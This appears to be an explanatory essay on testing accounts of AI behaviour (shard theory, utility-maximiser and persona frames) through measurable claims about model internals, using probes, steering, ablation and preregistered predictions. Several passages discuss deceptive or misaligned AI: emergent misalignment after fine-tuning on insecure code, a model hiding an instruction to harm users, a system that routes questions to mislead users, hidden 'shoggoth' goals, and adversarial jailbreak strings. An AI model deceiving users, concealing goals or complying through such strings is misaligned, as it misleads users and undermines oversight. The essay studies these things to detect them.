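# Testing behavioral explanations of AI systems through claims about model internals

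## Behavioral frames and what can be measured inside a model

Developers make a neural network by setting up a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and running a training procedure that tunes them until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the rules that result. People who want to explain what a trained AI system does, or guess what it will do next, therefore tend to use a general picture, such as that the system is pursuing a goal, is a bundle of habits, or is playing a character. A *frame* is a general picture of this kind that people apply across different behaviors and systems.

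Frames affect practical decisions. Someone who thinks of an AI system as a planner with one goal will worry about what it might do to secure that goal, while someone who thinks of it as a performer will worry about which characters it has learned to perform. It therefore matters whether a frame is right, but many frames can be made to fit any behavior. To address this, some researchers restate a frame as an *internal claim*, a statement about the numbers inside the network that a measurement could contradict.

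### How a frame comes to forbid nothing

A program might be trained to move a mouse through mazes that each contain a piece of cheese, and might also pick up a tendency to head for the top-right corner. An observer explains the mouse's behavior by two drives, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Whichever the mouse reaches, the observer says that drive was stronger. If the mouse wavers halfway, the observer says the drives were equally strong, and if it sits still, the observer infers another drive, perhaps for rest.

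The observer can explain every outcome, but only after seeing it. They infer the strength of each drive from the behavior it is supposed to explain, so they could not have predicted the mouse's behavior in the next maze with any confidence. A claim about drives can still be testable. If the observer had said that the cheese drive wins whenever the cheese lies within five squares of the mouse, seeing the mouse walk past cheese three squares away would refute the claim. The original explanation might even be true, in some sense, but no run of the maze could show that it is.

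### Three frames that recur

Shard theory began as an account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, credits it to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They propose that human values are influences on decisions, called *shards*, that past rewards formed and only certain contexts activate. For example, when someone decides to tell a joke and a friend smiles, the person's reward circuitry fires, and the thought of telling a joke grows stronger and starts to occur in similar situations. The theory also applies to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes an AI system's rewarded actions more likely. David Udell's *Shard Theory* presents it as a research program linking the schedule of rewards to the values an agent learns. On this view, the mouse has a cheese shard and a corner shard, and the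 layout of the maze determines how strongly each one influences its next step.

The idea of a planner with a single goal comes from economics and decision theory. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. Much of the support for this frame comes from coherence arguments. An agent that would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and another to swap the banana for an apple can end up with the apple it started with and three cents less. To avoid every such loss, an agent must rank outcomes consistently and, given some further assumptions about risk, act as if it were maximizing expected utility. In this frame, the mouse has one goal and a map of the maze, and it searches for the best route.

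Language models can also be described as players of characters. A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how such a model can be used for chat. A hidden opening passage introduces a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue, and the model plays the assistant by continuing the text in a way that fits. The training text also includes novels, screenplays and interviews with many other characters, and a user can draw the model into playing one of them, such as the rejected lover or the rogue AI of science fiction. Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into a product, then establishes one default character, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) calls the Assistant.

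A *persona* is a character that a model can represent and speak as, though people use the word loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the term more strictly, as the set of traits, values and style that persists across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict behavior. Under this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, unless their values are inconsistent. This is an improvement, but an observer who is free to redescribe the situation after each surprise can still make almost any behavior fit.

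### What would count against each frame

In the comments on the original essay on human values, a reader asked whether shard theory makes falsifiable predictions that could be tested in experiments on, for example, bias or moral decisions. A respondent replied that the best way to falsify the theory is through its assumptions. If the brain did no reinforcement learning, the essay's reasoning would fail. If evolution had built human values in as separate modules, shards would probably explain little about them. The respondent said the theory as a whole is harder to test experimentally, because a person's present shards are so sensitive to past rewards and the right history could produce all sorts of values. The respondent granted that the theory does not rule out wide ranges of values or actions, but thought it shouldn't, since people seem to hold a wide range of values.

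This answer is candid, but it gives no particular reason to believe in shards. Plenty of theories assume that the brain learns from reward, and evidence for that assumption supports all of them about equally. The essay did try to name something the theory rules out. It said a person would not have a shard for timidity around sunflowers, because no past reward would have grown one. Another reader replied that a person could learn timidity around nature in general, with sunflowers as a strong symbol of nature. The two sides could not settle the matter because nobody has a full record of anyone's past rewards.

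LawrenceC, a writer on the Alignment Forum, condensed the theory into nine theses in December 2022 and found that it lacked a precise definition of a shard and a procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent. LawrenceC suggested starting with small agents that researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The reward history of such an agent is known, and anyone with a copy of its network can examine the internals.

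The planner frame has the same weakness in a form that one can prove. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, sets out Shah's starting point, which others had noticed before: any behavior at all maximizes expected utility for some utility function, even that of a creature that merely twitches. The construction takes one line. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* a possible action, and define

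U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at every step and could not earn more by acting differently. So the mouse is a perfect maximizer whether it takes the cheese or walks past it.

Defenders of the planner frame answer that nobody had such a contrived function in mind. They mean preferences about how the world turns out, and they expect developers to select for AI systems that are good at bringing outcomes about. This reply seems fair, but all the frame's content then comes from a restriction on the utility function and a prediction about what developers will do. The case would be different for a network that stored an explicit utility function and searched for actions that scored well on it, because a stored function has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to produce recognizable goals. Whether a network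 contains such a function is a question about its internals.

Shanahan and colleagues give an example that shows how broadly role-play applies as an explanation. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. A knowledgeable helper would have known better or admitted ignorance, but a model playing such a helper from the standpoint of 2018 would be expected to make this mistake. If the model had admitted ignorance, role-play would have explained that too, since the model would have been playing an honest helper. They accept that different confident falsehoods have different explanations and hold that role-play sheds light on all of them. This breadth is useful in a vocabulary, which is what they set out to provide, but it is a drawback in a hypothesis because either answer would fit.

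Behavior can still count against some rivals of the role-play frame. In the game of twenty questions, a user asks a model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A player who had settled on an object at the start could not do that. But the result concerns only whether the model had chosen an object in advance, and Shanahan and colleagues expressly decline to take a stance on whether the network contains explicit representations of its characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which develops the same frame further, concedes that it is often difficult to judge whether a behavior is evidence for the frame.

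### Why look inside

Two frames can fit every observed action and still describe different computations behind it. Suppose one theorist thinks the mouse runs on two separate circuits, one pulling it toward the cheese (more strongly when the cheese is near) and one pulling it toward the corner. Another thinks it runs on a single planner that assigns a value to both places, discounts each for distance and works out the best route. With suitable settings, the two accounts predict the same path through every maze on record, but they predict different effects from damaging the network. Disabling the cheese circuit should leave the mouse still able to find the corner, whereas disabling the planner should impair its ability to find either place.

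Another reason is that testers may not think of the right test. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, warn that a model may appear to have the intended goal while competently pursuing another, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. The network they studied was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in a five-by-five block at the top right, so going for the cheese and going for the corner looked much the same during training. Moving the cheese elsewhere is a purely behavioral way to distinguish the two goals, but it requires a tester to think of trying it.

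Rival accounts of a language model can differ even more. Marks and colleagues describe two views of what produces a helpful assistant's behavior, and even a year of pleasant conversations would be consistent with both. In the "masked shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster, the network has inscrutable goals of its own and plays the assistant to achieve them. In the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and any goals on display belong to the character it simulates.

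Looking inside a network tests a behavioral frame only if researchers first use the frame to predict what they should find there, or what should happen when they intervene on the network. Without such a prediction, an observer who could always say "the cheese drive won" can just as easily point to whatever part of the network is active and call it the cheese drive.

### The measuring tools

An *activation* is a number that the network computes while it processes an input. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with each new maze or sentence. Networks compute activations in layers, each using the results of earlier layers. In a network that processes images, a learned filter passes over the image and produces a grid of activations, one for each position. This grid is called a *channel*. About halfway through, the network that Mini and colleagues examined has 128 channels,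 each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Observing a channel can show that its activations track something in the input, such as the position of the cheese, but not that later layers use those activations.

Researchers can also treat a layer's activations as a single point in a space with one dimension for each activation. A *direction* is a vector in that space that researchers take to stand for a property. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* applies the idea to character traits, and *The Assistant Axis* computes vectors for whole characters from activations recorded while a model follows instructions to answer as those characters. A direction can show that a property goes along with a consistent shift in the activations, but the name researchers give the direction is a guess until they test it.

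The simplest way to get a direction is subtraction. Take a layer with only two activations. A maze with cheese produces (1, 3), and the same maze without the cheese produces (0, 2). The difference vector is

(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

Now the network receives a new maze, also with cheese, and computes (1, 5). A researcher steps in at this layer and subtracts the difference vector:

(1, 5) − (1, 1) = (0, 4).

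The remaining layers then run on (0, 4), and the researcher checks whether the mouse now ignores the cheese. Adding or subtracting a direction while the network runs is called *steering*. The new activations are *a* + *cv*, where *a* is what the network computed, *v* is the direction, and the number *c* sets the size and sign of the change. In this example, *c* is −1.

The vector (1, 1) contains everything that differed between the two original mazes, so the mazes have to match in all respects except the cheese, or researchers have to average over many pairs and hope that the accidental differences cancel. There is also no guarantee that (0, 4) is what the network would have computed for the new maze with its cheese removed. Steering can show that a push along a direction is enough to change behavior, but not that the network relies on that direction without steering. A large enough push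 in almost any direction will disturb something.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations without changing them. It usually computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether the total passes a threshold. In the two-number layer, a probe could use only the first activation and output "cheese" when it exceeds 0.5. It would be right about (1, 3) and (0, 2), and it would output "no cheese" for the steered (0, 4), whatever the mouse then did. Marks and colleagues mention that Anthropic builds probes for traits such as deception when it audits models before release. A probe can show that the information is present in a readable form, but the network may never use it.

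*Ablation* means setting chosen activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, to see what the network needs them for. If the mouse stops finding the cheese but still walks sensibly to the corner, its cheese-seeking depended in some way on those activations. But if the network hardly ever produces zero at that point, the damage can come from later layers receiving unusual input rather than from the loss of information. An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may be doing the same job.

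*Resampling* avoids the strange values. Researchers run the network on a second maze, record the chosen activations, and substitute them for the originals while the network works on the first maze. Mini and colleagues used this to check whether certain channels carry the position of the cheese. If the channels carry only that, activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same spot should make no difference, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should send the mouse toward that other spot. Either prediction can fail, so this is a more demanding test than plain ablation. Resampling can show which information the chosen activations carry into the network's decision, but not that they are the only ones carrying it. Mini and colleagues concluded that other activations also carried the position of the cheese.

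All these methods start from a property or a set of activations that a researcher has already picked out, whereas a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, starts from the activations alone. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of *features*, each with its own direction, using only a few features for any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and label it, for example as sarcasm or secrecy. An SAE can find components that nobody thought to look for, but the labels may be wrong, and the features that people find easy to label may not be typical of what the network computes. Marks and colleagues raise this last concern about their own evidence. Structures that a language model keeps from its early training on human text may be easier to interpret than structures it acquires later. A search that mostly finds the easier ones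 would make the model seem to play human characters more than it does.

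## Rewriting a frame as claims that a measurement could refute

A frame usually contains several ideas. Someone who explains the mouse's behavior with a cheese drive and a corner drive may mean that the network computes where the cheese is, that this information affects how the mouse moves, that the two drives run on separate circuits, or that no third drive exists. Any of these could be false while the rest are true. If nobody separates them, a defender can quietly drop whichever idea fails a test and keep the frame. Researchers can prevent this by writing down each idea separately and naming a measurement that would show it to be false.

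### Six kinds of internal claim

Most of what a frame implies about a network falls under one of six kinds of claim. The table applies them to the mouse.

| Kind of claim | Example | Tool | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A middle layer contains the position of the cheese | Probe | On new mazes, the probe does no better than a guess from the layout of the walls |
| Cause | Those activations draw the mouse toward the cheese | Steering, ablation or resampling | The mouse takes the same route after researchers change them |
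| Context | The cheese circuit is active only when the cheese is near | Recording and ablation in many mazes | The circuit is as active, and matters as much, when the cheese is far away |
| Separability | Researchers can weaken the cheese drive and leave the corner drive alone | Ablation or steering of each drive in turn | Every change that weakens one drive weakens the other equally |
| Completeness | Nothing else drives the mouse | Resampling everything except the two circuits | The route still changes |
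| Origin | The corner drive formed in the second half of training | The same tests on copies saved during training | The copy from the halfway point already has the drive |

Each test relies on further assumptions, and a prediction may fail because one of them is false. A presence test assumes that the probe detects the property itself rather than something correlated with it. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports that deception probes caught 89% of deceptive cases when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% when the test controlled for which model wrote the text. The probes had learned to recognize the model rather than deception. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because it may be in another layer or in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

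Causal tests share the weaknesses of steering and ablation. The main one is that unnatural activations can disrupt a network by themselves. Researchers can check for this by pushing the activations just as far in a random direction. If that disrupts the mouse's behavior equally, the original result is poor evidence for a claim about cheese.

A researcher testing a context claim has to define the contexts beforehand, because no measurement could refute the claim if the researcher decides what counts as "near" after seeing when the circuit was active. Whether two drives seem separable depends on how precise the tool is. Ablating a whole layer may make them seem inseparable when a finer ablation would separate them. They may also seem separable when the damage has impaired everything the mouse does and just happened to show up in one drive first.

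Completeness is the hardest of the six to support, because a single leftover influence refutes it and no number of successful tests proves it. In practice, researchers have to state how much leftover behavior they would tolerate. Mini and colleagues found that other activations also carried the position of the cheese, which would refute any claim that the channels they had picked were the only ones. Origin claims require saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, and assume that a measurement means the same thing at every checkpoint. A probe fitted to the finished network may fail on an early checkpoint because the early network encodes the same information differently.

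A claim can also pass a fair test without favoring its frame over rival frames. The planner frame and the two-drive frame both require the model to represent the position of the cheese, so finding that representation supports both. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, address this problem in studies that call AI systems anxious or helpless. They ask for evidence that a particular history changed the system, which researchers can get by comparing it with an identical copy that lacks the history. They also ask researchers to exclude other explanations, such as that the model is extrapolating from descriptions of anxious people in its training text, and to run tests for which rival theories predict different results. Of the 43 studies they audited, most made the comparison with a copy, none excluded extrapolation from training text,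 and only three tested a theory against its rivals, all inconclusively. Rewriting a frame therefore also requires comparing its predictions with those of each rival and looking for a measurement on which they differ.

### Turner's list for shard theory

Alex Turner answered a reader of the maze research by listing claims that shard theory makes. The first is that agents have several goals, each of which becomes active in certain contexts. This combines a presence claim with a context claim. Another is that past rewards in similar situations, such as mazes with the cheese near the top-right corner, predict which goal will be active. This is a better context claim than the first because the training record determines the contexts before anyone looks at the activations.

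Turner also claims that each goal consists of smaller circuits, or "subshards", that researchers can manipulate separately. He mentions two channels in the maze network that had different effects when researchers intervened on them. This is a separability claim, and it would fail if changing any one of the circuits always had the same effect as changing the others. The claim that a reward schedule predicts which goals will form is about origin. Researchers can test it directly by changing the schedule, training again and checking whether the goals change as expected.

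No measurement of activations could refute one item on the list, Turner's claim that it is profitable to think of agents as having multiple contextual goals instead of a fixed objective. Turner credits the theory with prompting the maze project and speeding it up, which is a good reason to keep using it, but not a test of what is inside the network. The list also doesn't include a claim that shards are the complete explanation, so every testable item could still be true if somebody found a planner in the network alongside them.

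### The persona selection model as internal claims

The persona selection model (PSM) is the version of the role-play frame that Marks and colleagues published in February 2026. According to PSM, a network learns to predict text during pre-training, and in doing so learns to simulate many personas based on the people, fictional characters and AI systems in that text. Post-training then refines the network's picture of one of them, the Assistant, which is the persona users mainly interact with.

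They also state PSM in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the network a distribution over personas, and each post-training example serves as evidence about which persona the Assistant is. If *c* is a candidate persona, *x* a prompt and *y* the response in the training example, then the updated probability is

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c).

Suppose a base model gives a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious and 99% that it is well-meaning. Suppose also that a malicious assistant would slip a security hole into a program half the time, and a well-meaning one would do so by accident 5% of the time. After one training example with a security hole, the chance that the Assistant is malicious becomes

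(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.09.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how PSM explains *emergent misalignment*, the broad harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. Under PSM, training on the code examples produces an update about character.

Marks and colleagues allow that post-training can teach new abilities, that the Assistant can vary between conversations, that the network can break character, and that the simulation can be inaccurate. Most importantly, they leave open whether the Assistant explains everything an AI assistant does. These qualifications are sensible, but each one removes something that might have counted against PSM, so it helps to see which of the six kinds of claim are left. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly splits the persona picture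 into three hypotheses, with separate evidence for each.

PSM makes presence claims and cause claims. Marks and colleagues cite an SAE feature for inner conflict that is active both when Claude 3 Sonnet faces an ethical dilemma and when it processes stories about people who face one. They also cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features are active on text in which humans show those traits, and when researchers add them to the model's activations, the Assistant shows the same traits. If adding them had made no difference, or had changed the model's behavior in an unrelated way, that would have been evidence against PSM.

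Its context claim is that the persona the network represents changes with the conversation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests a version of this with a probe trained on the Assistant's preferences. When the model plays another character, the probe could keep tracking the Assistant's preferences or start tracking the new character's. It did the latter, predicting the preferences of every other persona tested better than if one assumed they matched the Assistant's. This suggests that personas share a representation of preference, which limits separability because changing that representation should affect every persona that uses it.

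*Story Imprinting* (2026) found another kind of sharing. After fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters, an Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled, although the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. The updating rule alone does not predict this. PSM can accommodate it by adding to the second clause that the network represents the Assistant partly with the same activations as similar humans. This addition is plausible but needs its own test.

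### Does post-training reuse what pre-training built?

PSM's riskiest claim is the origin claim, that post-training reuses the network's existing representations of characters in novels and web forums and mostly changes which persona the network selects. Post-training could instead have built the Assistant from scratch, with representations unrelated to those.

Several findings are consistent with this. Marks and colleagues report that an SAE trained on a base model usually works well on the post-trained version of the same model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits taken from early in pre-training still steered the finished model. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes for emotion did as well on base models as on models that had gone through instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

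Marks and colleagues' caveat that representations from pre-training may be easier to find, which they call a streetlight effect, applies to this evidence too. They also report that some features exist only in post-trained models. In one study these made up less than 1% of all features, but the number of features is a poor guide to their importance. The new ones often concern refusal, false information, questions about the model's emotions and the markers that divide a chat into turns, and some of these strongly affect how an assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues say they have no good way to tell whether such features extend the Assistant persona or were learned from scratch.

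One way to avoid the streetlight effect is to use a test that doesn't require anyone to interpret a feature. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) starts from an effect called subliminal learning. Researchers tell a model that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. Another model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also comes to express a love of owls. The numbers must carry some information about owls, though it isn't obvious what. Amram reasons that if PSM is right that personas come from pre-training, then a base model, which has had no post-training, should be able to detect this information.

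Amram gave a base model a short description of an owl-loving assistant, followed by a number sequence *x*, and computed how probable the model found that sequence. Amram then did the same with a description of a train-loving assistant. The score is

Λ(x) = log P(x | owl description) − log P(x | train description),

and a high score is a guess that the author loved owls. The accuracy measure is the chance that an owl-lover's output scores higher than a train-lover's, so guessing would give 0.5. One sequence gave 0.62, and adding up the scores of 30 gave 0.96. The post-trained model that had written the numbers managed only 0.61 over 30 sequences when Amram simply asked it which assistant had written each one.

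The method also worked on ordinary advice. Amram told a model that it secretly wished to harm the user but should act helpful for now, and removed any answer that looked suspicious. Over 30 answers, the base model distinguished the model with this instruction from one with no hidden instruction with a score of 0.94, while the two post-trained models that Amram asked directly scored 0.48 and 0.36. But when the models wrote numbers instead of advice, the base model couldn't distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish to befriend (0.52). On text, it could no longer distinguish owl-lovers from eagle-lovers once Amram had also instructed them not to mention the animal, so its earlier success may have depended partly on word choice.

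Scores near 0.5 throughout would have counted against PSM, so this was a real test, but only of its claim about origin. Any account on which post-training leaves most of the network unchanged would predict the same result. That includes the masked shoggoth, since an alien playing characters would presumably use the ones pre-training supplied.

### Errors that no character would make

AI assistants sometimes do things that a person or fictional character would rarely do. They have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the *r*'s in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute most such errors to limited capability, and illustrate this with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, not known the correct temperature, or used the digits to send a coded message. Only the coded message would be evidence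 against the idea that the text portrays a character.

This distinction is reasonable, but as it stands it could excuse almost any error. Restating the excuse as a claim about activations makes it testable. If the network misjudges which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger because it can't compare them, a probe should not find the correct comparison in its activations when it makes the error, and the network should make the same mistake when it plays a mathematician. If the probe did find the correct comparison, the defender would need another explanation.

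One of Marks and colleagues' examples already needs another explanation. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then reversed itself. The model could obviously do the sum. Marks and colleagues suggest that it expected the Assistant both to answer "No" to easy yes-or-no arithmetic questions and to be knowledgeable, and failed to reconcile the two expectations. On that account, the "No" comes from the Assistant character and should become less common when the network plays a different character. If the network answered "No" to such questions whichever character it played, the cause would look more like a habit of the network than a trait of the Assistant.

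Marks and colleagues make a similar argument about adversarial strings, sequences of near-gibberish that get a model to comply with harmful requests. They doubt that the string makes the Assistant seem like a more compliant person, and compare its effect to getting a story's author drunk. A reader wondered why the string couldn't have changed the character instead. Activations could help distinguish these explanations too. If the reader is right, the activations that represent the persona should move away from the Assistant while the network processes the string. If Marks and colleagues are right, they should stay about where they were, at least until the model has begun its answer with something like "Sure".

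### The coin flip and where the agency lies

PSM can most easily avoid refutation on the question of completeness, because it leaves open whether something besides the Assistant has goals. Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from a masked shoggoth with its own goals to an operating system with none, though post-training may have added simple extras to the operating system, such as a filter on its output.

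The router view falls in between. On this view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that chooses which persona will speak. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the mechanism might learn to switch personas whenever a user seemed bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas did. The router must always use some persona, and because it is crude, it may stop working in situations unlike those in training. A reader asked why a router couldn't be more sophisticated, even as sophisticated as a shoggoth, and one author agreed that they had only meant to mark a few points on a spectrum.

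Marks and colleagues then report a result that one might have hoped would help decide between these views. They wrote a message in which a user offers the model two tasks and says they will flip a coin to pick one. In one version, heads means working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result of the flip. The network has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's, and a neutral predictor should treat the coin as fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it tended to favor the side that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model typically stayed close to even.

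The result counts against the strictest operating-system view, on which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. The other views can all explain it. Perhaps the shoggoth has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. Perhaps the network has learned to generate stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, which Marks and colleagues call the narrative view. Or perhaps the Assistant's traits have spread to the other speakers that the network simulates. This "persona leakage" would be compatible with a looser operating-system view.

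In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) made the result more informative by testing when it appears and what changes it. Nguyen used 10 harmless and 10 harmful tasks, and swapped the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that a bias toward the word "heads" would cancel out. The lean toward the harmless task appeared in most of the post-trained models from three open families and was generally stronger in larger ones. One small model leaned slightly toward the harmful task, for unknown reasons. The lean was near zero in the base models.

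The developers of the OLMo models released checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so Nguyen could directly test a claim about the lean's origin. In the chat version, the lean appeared at the stage that trains the model to favor the better of two answers. The reasoning version went through a stage of the same name, but that stage compared the quality of reasoning instead of chat responses, and the lean never appeared. Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. The users in those training examples made only ordinary requests, but the lean shrank, and it reversed in two of the three versions of the smallest model.

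These findings make it unlikely that the model has only learned what users are like. Safety training contains many harmful requests, so such a model should expect the harmful task to come up more often rather than less often. Nguyen concludes that the lean follows the Assistant's character, and finds that it tends to be larger for the tasks the Assistant most dislikes.

Two readings remain. The Assistant may be a character whose influence spreads beyond its own lines, or post-training may have put preferences into the predictor itself, so the underlying network is no longer neutral. Nguyen proposes to separate these readings by training models to be characters with different tastes and checking whether the coin's lean follows those tastes. This would be useful, but a preference in the predictor might also follow the training. Changing the character with a prompt as well would help, because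 that leaves the weights unchanged. The lean should shift with the new character if it comes from whichever character the network is playing, but most of it should stay if it is in the predictor.

### Published objections to PSM

Soon after PSM appeared, one reader objected that its supporters could have explained most of their evidence just as well if the results had been the opposite. For example, the reader argued that if fine-tuning on insecure code had left models harmless, supporters would have counted that as evidence for PSM too, because many well-meaning programmers write insecure code.

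One of the authors replied that the training examples were much more blatant than ordinary carelessness, and that the prior rate of malice doesn't matter if one compares the model with itself before fine-tuning. In the invented example above, the chance of malice is still small at 9%, as the critic can point out, but it was 1% before. That increase supports the author's reply, but only because the reply commits to a particular prediction, that malicious behavior will become more common than it was. The author also granted that a null result would not have been strong evidence against PSM. The actual result could still support PSM if emergent misalignment was unlikely but PSM made it somewhat less so. To show that, someone would have had to say so in advance, and the critic mainly asked for surprising predictions of this kind. Amram's experiment comes closer to such a prediction than most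 of the original evidence does.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues against the idea that the Assistant is one character among many. It responds to an exchange between the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that Claude "realizes" the Assistant and does not merely play it, and Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote PSM. Lindsey asked whether Claude also realizes John F. Kennedy when it continues a transcript in Kennedy's voice. The essay answers that the cases differ because a simulated Kennedy can't sign a check or walk anywhere, and would soon notice that he knew every common programming language. The Assistant expects users and code interpreters, and does encounter them. Training that involves contact with the world should therefore favor the Assistant as the network's model of itself.

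The essay finds the current internal evidence unpersuasive. A man who came to believe he was Jesus would probably keep using the same brain representations of the world, with some subtle change in what "self" refers to. Both sides therefore expect shared representations, so finding more of them won't show which side is right. The essay looks instead for a difference in how accurately each character can predict the system's own behavior, which researchers could measure.

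Another critic accepts PSM for the sake of argument but doubts that it will last. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that a reasoning model may propose an answer, write "wait", propose another and pick the best. This loop has nothing to do with personas, although a persona may affect which answers the model proposes and which it picks. Heavy reinforcement learning strengthens the loop and could also push a model far beyond any character in its training text, with no example of how the Assistant should behave there. A reader replied that traits from earlier training would mostly persist as the model grew more capable. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training could allow agency outside any persona, but had not noticed PSM predicting less well over 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They describe that as an intuition. A completeness claim about one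 generation of models would need to be tested again on the next.

### Alice and Bob

An appendix by Marks and colleagues gives a small example of two accounts of a network that predict the same behavior but different internals. A base model has learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a version of Alice who knows what happened and pretends not to. Or it might speak as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know, so in the second case no character lies, but the system still misleads its users by routing those questions to Bob.

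A test of whether the network still represents the facts about the Olympics while it denies knowing them would probably not separate the accounts, because a network can play an ignorant character and still retain the facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned a model to speak as historical figures such as Darwin and used truth probes to measure how it represented their mistaken beliefs. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, the beliefs moved only 0.05 toward true, although the model gave the character's identity in 98% of tests. More thorough character training moved them 0.12. The study tested false beliefs rather than gaps in knowledge, so the comparison with Bob is loose, but a probe that found the facts would hardly prove that Alice was lying.

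Better tests look for signs of lying and of a switch between Alice and Bob in the model's activations. Researchers could find a direction that distinguishes Alice from Bob by comparing activations on ordinary questions, and a direction for lying by using cases where other characters lie. The lying and switching accounts make opposite predictions about the activations along these directions.

| Test during a question about the Olympics | If Alice is lying | If the network switches to Bob |
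|---|---|---|
| Read the Alice–Bob direction | Stays at Alice | Moves to Bob |
| Read the lying direction | Active | Inactive |
| Subtract the lying direction | The model tells what it knows | The model still denies knowing |
| Push the activations back toward Alice | The model still denies knowing | The model tells what it knows |

The first two rows test for presence, and the last two test for cause. If all four results for a network matched one column, they would be hard to explain with the other account.

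The lying direction is the weak point. Anthropic researchers who built a dataset of lies define a lie as knowingly saying something false, and they find out what a model knows by asking it the same question in a neutral setting. That won't work for the Olympics, because this model denies knowing about them in every setting. The examples of lying would have to come from other subjects, where the model does admit what it knows in a neutral setting. They would also have to include honest statements of ignorance, or the direction might represent "I don't know" and be active for Bob too. Even with careful examples, the labels are uncertain, since about a quarter of Anthropic's changed after a further check.

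Training could instead have added a filter that detects mentions of the Olympics and produces a denial whoever is speaking, as the looser operating-system view allows. Then the lying direction would be inactive, the persona would still be Alice, and neither intervention would make the network state the facts. But badly chosen directions could give the same results.

Readers of the original post suggested how to check whether such tools work. One proposed testing whether a probe trained on the Assistant's lies would detect the router's kind of deception. Another noted that researchers can easily train a model to change persona under a given condition, so they could deliberately build a router. They could also build a lying Alice and try the tests on both before using them on a network whose workings nobody knows.

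## Recording predictions before looking inside

The tests that separate Alice from Bob only help if a researcher commits to a prediction before seeing the results. Some researchers do this by preregistering, which means writing the prediction down, ideally somewhere with a public date.

Each member of Alex Turner's team recorded predictions throughout their study of the maze network, and in early 2023 the team invited everyone else to join in. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner (posting as TurnTrout) explained that they did this partly to avoid hindsight bias and partly to notice when they really were surprised. Researchers tend not to share failures, but Turner promised to publish the results either way and warned readers not to take publication as evidence that the methods had succeeded.

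### What a usable prediction contains

A usable prediction includes a quantity to measure, a threshold for it, a rule for deciding whether the claim came true, and a credence, which is the probability the predictor assigns to the claim. "It will be easy to stop the mouse from seeking cheese" is not usable because it doesn't define what counts as easy or as stopping.

One item on TurnTrout's questionnaire concerns how much an edit to the activations reduces the mouse's success at reaching the cheese. Respondents give a credence for each of four thresholds (50%, 70%, 90% and 99%). Only mazes with a "decision square" count. A decision square is a fork where the mouse must choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. The edit also must not reduce the mouse's success at reaching the corner by more than a quarter.

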